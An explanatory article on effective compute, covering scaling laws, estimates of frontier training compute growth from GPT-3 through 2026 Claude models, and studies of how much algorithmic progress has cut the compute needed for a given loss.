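# Growth in effective compute, and why it could outpace the growth of the human population

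## What effective compute measures

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training method relative to some earlier year. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds a method that needs half as much to get the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Researchers who study the pace of AI use the measure because it puts growth in chips and spending on the same scale as improvements in training methods.

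Much of the interest in effective compute comes from comparing AI with people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the amount of cognitive work AI systems can do is multiplying each year, by about 25 times for research. The number of human minds grows by a few percent a year, so once AI systems can do about as much cognitive work as people, the total would start to grow far faster than human research does now.

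### Computation, training and loss

"Compute" is the field's word for computation. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than an amount of computation.

Today's language models are neural networks, made up of a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training is the process that sets those values. Computers feed the network text, compare its predictions with what the text really contained, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rule of thumb that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take over from earlier work gives the total as

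C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a simple origin. Making a prediction costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections costs about four operations more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

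Running the finished model is called inference. It skips the corrections made during training, so the same model needs only about 200 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but it recurs with every use. OpenAI's 2020 blog post *AI and efficiency* says that a developer pays for training once, while inference costs rise with use and make up most of the cost of a successful system. Effective compute in its original sense concerns training. The number of copies of a model that can work at once depends on inference, so it does not necessarily grow at the same rate as effective compute.

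Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting text outside the training data. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural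 logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between.

Losses differ only slightly between models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports losses on a private test set of the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its newest models. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.8 takes the model from about 2.7 effective choices per token to 2.2. That drop looks small, but OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and nobody could have predicted that from the loss.

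Loss also misses much of the improvement in what models can do. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly improves its capabilities without changing its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. An estimate of effective compute based on loss alone would have shown very little growth over those years.

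### The scaling law

Loss falls with training compute in a regular way. A formula that describes the pattern, and that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, is a scaling law. In its simplest form it reads

L = E + k · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, k and a are positive constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training will let a model predict with certainty the word after "my sister's name is". More compute can reduce only the second term. The constant k sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

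Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which cuts it by about a fifth. Halving it takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute. These slow returns are why the field counts compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They also make better methods valuable, because even a modest improvement in loss might otherwise require vastly more compute.

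The one-term formula is a condensed version of a longer one. The scaling law that Ho and colleagues start from has separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β

with p, q, α and β as fitted constants. A small model leaves one kind of error and a small dataset another. When a developer splits a fixed budget between N and D in the way that minimises loss, both terms fall as the same power of C, and they merge into a single term with a = αβ/(α + β). The simple law therefore describes developers who divide their compute well. One who trains a huge model on too little text will do worse than it predicts.

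Nobody knows E precisely. OpenAI says it does not know the floor for its own test set, and expects that near the floor, ever smaller drops in loss will accompany larger gains in ability. Ho and colleagues could not estimate E well from their data either, and left it out of most versions of their model after checking that this did not change their estimates of how fast methods improve.

### Adding the efficiency of methods

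Effective compute enters the formula as a correction to C:

C_eff = A × C

A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance, compared with the methods of a base year, for which A equals 1. The scaling law becomes L = E + k · (A · C)^(−a), so doubling A lowers the loss as much as doubling C does and leaves E unchanged.

A hypothetical laboratory used 10^25 FLOP to train last year's model. This year its researchers find a method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, so A is 3. The laboratory also buys more chips and uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train the new model. Its physical compute has grown 5-fold and its effective compute 15-fold (3 × 5). The new model should reach the loss that last year's method would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach. If a is again 0.1, the reducible part of the loss falls by about 24%.

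Effective compute is a counterfactual quantity. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, introduced the idea to machine learning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They wanted a measure of progress in methods that was as concrete as the existing measures of progress in hardware. OpenAI's accompanying post compares effective compute to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

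Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet as their baseline. This 2012 network set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks by its success at labelling photographs in a collection called ImageNet. They trained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet's performance, which meant including the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They calculated this compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the collection and the number of passes.

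By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It made 22 times fewer passes over the training data, each using half the compute. The required compute had therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the old trend of transistor density doubling every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. Hernandez and Brown noted, however, that the figure of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30.

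Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the runs used 300,000 times more compute and methods became 25 times more efficient. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. The comparison is with 2012 models scaled up by brute force, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a giant computer, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe the answer.

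They also thought 25 was probably too low. Measuring savings on a task that some system can already do leaves out the advance that first made the task feasible. For example, scaling up an older method to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, might have taken a thousand times the compute or more.

The value of A depends on the target used to measure it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the pace Hernandez and Brown found could vary by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to add little. A hard target may be almost out of reach for an old method with any amount of compute, so the new method gets nearly all the credit.

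The compute a technique saves also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might reduce the compute needed by about 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25. Real techniques seem to follow a similar pattern. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023 in which the savings grew with model size. In terms of the scaling law, such a method changes the exponent a, so no single multiplier A can represent its effect at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results slightly less well than the version with fixed exponents, but the gap was too small to rule them out. A value of A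 is safest to use when its base year, target and training scale are stated. The greatest risk is in applying it to runs much larger or smaller than the ones that produced it.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. An annual growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year, so growth of 5x a year is a factor of 5 and growth of 4% a year is a factor of 1.04. If physical compute grows 5x in a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x. A common mistake is to add the two factors, which would give 8x.

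Logarithms do add, so they give a fair way to divide the growth between physical compute and better methods. In the example, ln 5 + ln 3 = ln 15, or 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. Physical compute accounts for 1.61/2.71 of the growth, about 59%, and methods for the other 41%. Ho and colleagues do the same for real language models. Projecting their trend from 2014 to 2023, they attribute a factor of 22,000 to better pretraining methods and a factor of about a million to physical compute, for a product of 22 billion. Physical compute contributed 6 of the 10.3 factors of ten. The 22,000 is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000.

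Many sources give doubling times instead of growth factors. A quantity with annual growth factor g has grown by g^t after t years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2/ln g years, or in months

doubling time = 12 · ln 2/ln g

| Annual growth factor g | ln g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (4% a year) | 0.039 | 17.7 years |
| 1.68 | 0.52 | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
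| 5 | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 15 | 2.71 | 3.1 months |

A doubling time of T months means an annual growth factor of 2^(12/T). Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months gives a factor of 1.68, or growth of 68% a year.

Small differences between estimates of halving time compound. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve (8, 6 and 7.5 months) and treats them as nearly the same. They are close enough over a single year, with growth factors of 2.8, 4 and 3. Over ten years, a 6-month halving time gives twenty halvings and an 8-month halving time gives fifteen, so the two projections differ by a factor of 32.

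## How fast training compute has grown

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The total increase is roughly 10,000-fold. Most leading developers keep the figures for their models secret, so much of the trend is based on outsiders' estimates.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

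There are two common methods. The first is the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, which needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table of notable models.

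Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which pass each token through only part of the network, so the parameter count in the formula should include only the parameters used for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch's figure of 3.4 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too high.

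The second method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the same Llama model on Nvidia's H100, a chip that can do up to 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used, and a utilisation of around 40%. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the estimate is

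(3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 16% more than the first method gives. Some of the chip-hours probably went on faults and restarts.

When a developer publishes the inputs, the estimate is usually accurate to well within a factor of two. For an undisclosed model, analysts have to infer the number of chips from reports about data centres and spending, or guess the model's size from the price and speed at which the developer serves it. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of three or more in either direction. Even if analysts knew the chips and the dates exactly, they would still be unsure of the total, because most chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers seldom announce which they used.

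Such an error matters less when the comparison covers a longer period. Suppose compute really grew 5x a year, and an analyst's estimate for the latest model is off by a factor of three. Measured growth would be between 4.2x and 6x a year over six years, but could be anywhere from 1.7x to 15x over a single year. Fitting a line to hundreds of models averages out much of the random error, but it can't remove a bias that the estimates share, and Epoch has to assume there is none.

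### How the choice of models changes the trend

Epoch estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope, which gives the annual growth factor, depends heavily on which models are plotted.

The broadest set is Epoch AI's notable models. A model qualifies if the paper introducing it has over 1,000 citations, if it set a record on a well-known benchmark, if it has historical importance, or if many people use it. Epoch's headline figure is that training compute for these models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, although the regression published with the data, which covers 428 models up to September 2025, gives 4.7x. The set includes many models trained with little compute for their time. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took about a seventh of the compute that Epoch estimates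 for GPT-4, released more than two years earlier.

Tracking growth in the largest training runs requires a narrower set of models. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. It also analyzed language models separately.

| Models included | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
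| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest, with those programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

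Even without the language models, five years of growth multiplies compute by anywhere from about 390 (at 3.3x per year) to about 4,200 (at 5.3x per year).

The 9.5x for language models mostly reflects catching up. In 2018 language models were far smaller than the largest image models. OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June of that year. A month earlier, an image model called ResNeXt-101 had taken nearly 500 times as much. Developers could therefore scale up language models very quickly until the models reached the frontier of the whole field, around the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020. After that, language models could grow only as fast as the frontier, at about 5x a year. The figure people now usually cite comes from this later growth, and the interval around it is wide.

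Growth in frontier training compute seems to have slowed around 2018. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that this may be because early experiments used far less compute than researchers had available, so researchers could scale up quickly on existing machines. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took time to build.

The size of the slowdown depends heavily on two versions of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Most of their compute was used to simulate games that produced training data. When Epoch included them in 2024, growth looked faster before 2018 and slower afterward. But in Epoch's later table, AlphaGo Zero has only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for a Google translation system from the year before, so it no longer stands out. The lower figure probably excludes the simulated games. Whether to count such compute matters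 again now, because reinforcement learning for language models also consists largely of generating attempts at tasks.

The same program explains much of an older, much faster estimate that is now only of historical interest. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* put the doubling time for the largest runs at 3.4 months, or about 11.5x growth a year. It reported the 300,000-fold rise that Hernandez and Brown combined with their efficiency estimate. The analysis measured growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, counting the simulated games, over the years when researchers were first moving from a few chips to large clusters.

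Epoch also checked its rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year would put the largest model of March 2023 at 10^25 FLOP, and 5x would put it at 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch estimates that it took 2 × 10^25. The agreement is reassuring, but the projection wasn't a real forecast, because the rates came partly from the models they were used to predict. The data available before GPT-3 show growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier ones. Those rates would put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range of almost a factor of nine.

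### Money, chips and time

Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the 5x annual growth in training compute, measured in logarithms, and more computation per dollar accounts for the rest. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5x a year. If compute rose 5x a year over the same period, computation per dollar must have risen by 5/3.5, or about 1.4x a year. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation.

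The close match is partly luck, because the two measurements cover different years. Value for money has also improved in jumps. Epoch found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became the bulk of new spending. The split between money and hardware could therefore be quite different in any particular year.

In terms of the hardware formula, the growth also comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Runs have become about 1.4x longer each year. If utilisation stays about the same, that leaves growth of 5/1.4, or about 3.6x a year, for the number and speed of the chips together. If, for illustration, each chip became 1.4x faster a year, the number of chips in the largest runs would have to grow by about 2.6x a year.

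The two divisions describe the same growth. A developer in effect pays by the chip-hour, so 1,000 chips running for two months cost about as much as 2,000 chips running for one. More chips and longer runs therefore both count as higher spending. Faster chips raise computation per dollar only to the extent that their speed has risen more than their price.

Unlike adding chips, lengthening a training run doesn't require a developer to build anything. But if run length grows 1.4x a year, a one-month run becomes a run of more than five months after five years, and a run much longer than a year risks being out of date before it ends. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs, so unless runs keep getting longer, the largest ones must use a rising share of that computing power.

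### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The largest training runs kept growing through mid-2025, but somewhat more slowly than 5x a year. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at ten times that. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out the same month with an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July with 5.0 × 10^26, the largest figure in the table. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose about 24-fold in 2.3 years, or 3.9x a year. Growth at 5x a year would have taken it to about 9 × 10^26.

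In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, its best model at the time, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times more compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to post-training.

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways of training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that this made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, at about a hundredth of the cost. It also estimates that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million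 of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch had limited data.

This explains how OpenAI could get a better model for less, but OpenAI could have made an even better one by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't have time. Each attempt at reinforcement learning costs more on a larger model, and getting it right takes many experiments and a lot of well-designed training material. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch thinks this pressure led OpenAI to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and release the result.

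If Epoch is right, the fall was temporary. Post-training could be scaled up with little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon match pretraining compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss began improving again with GPT-5.3, which fits this account. This is weak evidence, though, because better methods would have the same effect on loss as more compute.

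### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's models are a harder test for the trend, because the company itself has given a figure for their training compute. In December 2026, its chief science officer published the Claude models' pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to OpenAI's release of its own. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had set new records for capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN passed on to the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

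Grok 4 had used five times that much in 2025. Anthropic also seems to have expected a larger increase. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It added that future models would be much bigger, according to the exchange quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model below 10^26 is at most about three times as big. Growth at 5x a year from February 2025 would have reached about 5 × 10^26 by November 2026.

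The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the same LessWrong thread the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be growth of about 3.6x a year since Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024. For the next, larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs had grown 5x a year since Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

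These guesses deserve little weight on their own, because even a careful outside estimate can be far off when a developer publishes nothing. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models, but after the disclosure considered a figure four times lower.

Kaplan says this is because methods have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. This matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

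The compute count for a single model may leave out part of what it took to make it. Developers often train a smaller model on text that a larger one has written. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one, which the usual convention excludes. Nesov suspects that one of the later Opus models was trained partly on text from Mythos. If so, its low figure omits a much larger training run that helped produce it, and that run may be counted elsewhere or not at all.

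### What a line through the largest runs leaves out

A trend fitted to the largest training runs can continue smoothly despite all of this. A model enters the top ten only if it was trained with enough compute, so GPT-5 and the smaller Claude models would mostly drop out of the data, however capable they are. If every leading developer switched to smaller runs, few new points would appear, and the fitted line would keep almost the same slope for some time.

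Secrecy makes this worse, because Epoch leaves out any model for which it has no compute estimate. Its table up to September 2025 omits GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and all Claude 4 models. Only three models in the table exceed 10^26 FLOP, and two of them, Grok 3 and Grok 4, are from xAI, so the recent end of the trend depends a good deal on what one company chose to do.

Training compute for the best-performing models grew much more slowly over the same period. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year. At 5x a year, they would have used 56 times GPT-4's compute.

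Multiplying the 5x yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute for a developer who applies the latest methods to the largest run that anyone can afford. Most of the leading models between 2023 and 2025 were not made that way, so their effective compute must have grown mainly through better methods, including better post-training.

A developer's total compute use can grow even when its final training runs shrink. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Both are rough figures that Epoch derived from press reports about the company's finances. They include experiments as well as final training runs, and experiments account for most of the spending. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects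 that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less, which would be at most a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If a company spends a tenth of its research compute budget on a final run, halving that run saves only about 5% of the total.

Much of the remaining compute goes to deciding what to put in the final run. Researchers try a new method or data mix on many small models before using it on a large one, and they test reinforcement learning tasks in the same way. Kaplan, too, calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require so much of it. A larger research budget can shrink the final run if the experiments find a method that needs less compute. If compute per dollar grew at Epoch's average rate of 1.49x, OpenAI's 1.8x increase in spending bought about 2.7 times as much research compute in 2025 as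 in 2024, while the final run of its main model got smaller.

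## How much less compute each year's methods need

In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of almost three a year. The true rate could easily be half or double that, and researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Much of it may come from better training data, or from one or two older inventions that save more compute as training runs get larger.

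### Fitting a trend to published models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers. They could use only the 231 models for which they knew the release date, number of parameters, training set size and loss on one of three standard collections of text. For the main analysis they kept at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper tend to use the same methods.

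They started from the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data. They then assumed that a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really has:

N_eff = N · e^(g·t)

D_eff = D · e^(h·t)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the rates at which methods get better at using parameters and data. Putting these into the scaling law gives

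L = E + p/(N · e^(g·t))^α + q/(D · e^(h·t))^β

The last step was to find the constants that best reproduced the published losses. Roughly speaking, comparing large and small models from the same period shows how much scale helps, which determines α and β. Comparing models of similar size from different periods shows how much methods have improved, which determines g and h.

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. If better methods make effective parameters grow at rate g and effective data at rate h, then effective compute grows at rate g + h from better methods alone, doubling every ln 2/(g + h) years. For example, if methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would rise 2 × 4 = 8-fold in two years, doubling every 8 months.

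The actual estimate was similar. Their preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is growth of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x). Erdil and Besiroglu used much the same method on image classifiers in 2022 and found that the compute needed halved about every nine months, so language models don't seem to be unusual.

### Why the interval is so wide

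Estimates are imprecise partly because there are few usable models from before 2017 and papers measured loss in slightly different ways. A deeper problem is that later models were usually larger too. If every model from 2020 were ten times the size of every model from 2018, no statistical method could separate the effect of size on loss from the effect of better methods. Real models from different years overlap in size enough to allow only a rough estimate.

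The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gives a similar doubling time of 7.8 months, but with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of between 1.5x and 64x a year.

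*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a bias that none of these intervals allows for. The formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, but some are ahead, and this may affect how much data they use. A laboratory with unusually good methods might beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect a larger one. Its models would then do well with little data, and the fit would understate how much data matters.

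That mistake inflates the estimated rate of progress. The fit measures how much loss falls each year at a fixed scale, then converts that fall into the amount of extra data that would have produced it. If data seems to matter little, that amount is huge, and methods appear to have improved more than they did. The opposite pattern, with the best laboratories also using the most data, would make progress look too slow. In a simulation by Whitfill with true progress of 45% a year, a moderate correlation in one direction raised the estimate to 93%, and one in the other direction lowered it to 16.5%.

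Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives only about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference means they overstated the rate about ninefold, and the doubling time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill offers this only as a rough first estimate, and the correction is probably far too large. Ho and colleagues left E out of most of their fits, and a curve fitted to the whole loss is always flatter than one fitted to the reducible part. Leaving out E also makes the yearly improvement look smaller, so much of the error should cancel when that improvement is divided by β.

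### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the experimenter chooses which method to use with how much compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had projected. They built a very small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retrained the network, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss predicts very poorly, as if choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens each time, but 5.3 was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

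| Change | What the component does | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | Decides how far to move each parameter | 1.87x |
| Rescaling values before each layer, not after | Keeps numbers in a workable range | 1.87x |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Shapes the output of each unit | 1.17x |
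| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | A simpler form of the same rescaling | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of the steps during training | Under 1.05x |

These savings also overlap. The team built a "retro" transformer with four old components at once. If the separate savings multiplied, it would have needed 3.43 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An old component can work badly in a modern network even though it worked well with the other components of its time. Anyone who estimates progress by multiplying gains from a list of papers will therefore overestimate it. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

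Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test some changes well on such small networks, so they used estimates from other papers for those, such as about 2x for mixtures of experts. All the changes together came to less than 100x, far short of 22,000x.

### Gains that grow with scale

The team found most of the missing gain when it compared networks of different sizes. Before the transformer arrived in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of the text. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens directly. The modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times less to reach a loss of 4.4.

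In the simple scaling law, this is a difference in the exponent a, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the transformer. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the small improvements since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

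The savings from one other change depended strongly on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their formula, ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier formula wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2025.

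They estimate a total gain of 6,930x from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23x a year. The scale-dependent changes account for 89% of this on a logarithmic scale. They compare the total with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x and conclude that only a factor of about three is missing. But the 22,000x covers only nine years, while their own estimate covers eleven. Eleven years at 2.83x, the annual rate they quote for Ho and colleagues, would give about 93,000x, so the missing factor is closer to 13. Better data and other improvements that the experiments didn't cover could therefore explain more of the total gain than their comparison suggests.

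A made-up example shows how this could mislead someone measuring progress. Suppose researchers invent a technique that makes training 2x as efficient in a run of 10^21 FLOP and 20x as efficient in a run of 10^24. Every developer adopts it immediately, and no one invents anything else. If the largest run starts at 10^21 FLOP and grows 5x a year, it reaches 10^24 after about 4.3 years. Over that time, the efficiency gain over the old method rises from 2x to 20x, or by about 71% a year, entirely because developers bought more chips.

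The old method would need 20 times as much compute to match the largest run, so the 20x gain is real. But a developer who still trains at 10^21 FLOP after 4.3 years gets only the original 2x. If the largest runs stopped growing, measured efficiency would stop growing too. An analyst who used the new technique as the baseline instead of the old one would find no progress in methods.

Gundlach and colleagues think something like this happened with real models. The compute of leading models has grown so regularly, by about 4.2x a year on the trend they use, that gains caused by scale look just like gains caused by the passing of time. They calculate that the advantage of a modern transformer with a mixture of experts over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year purely because of scale, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

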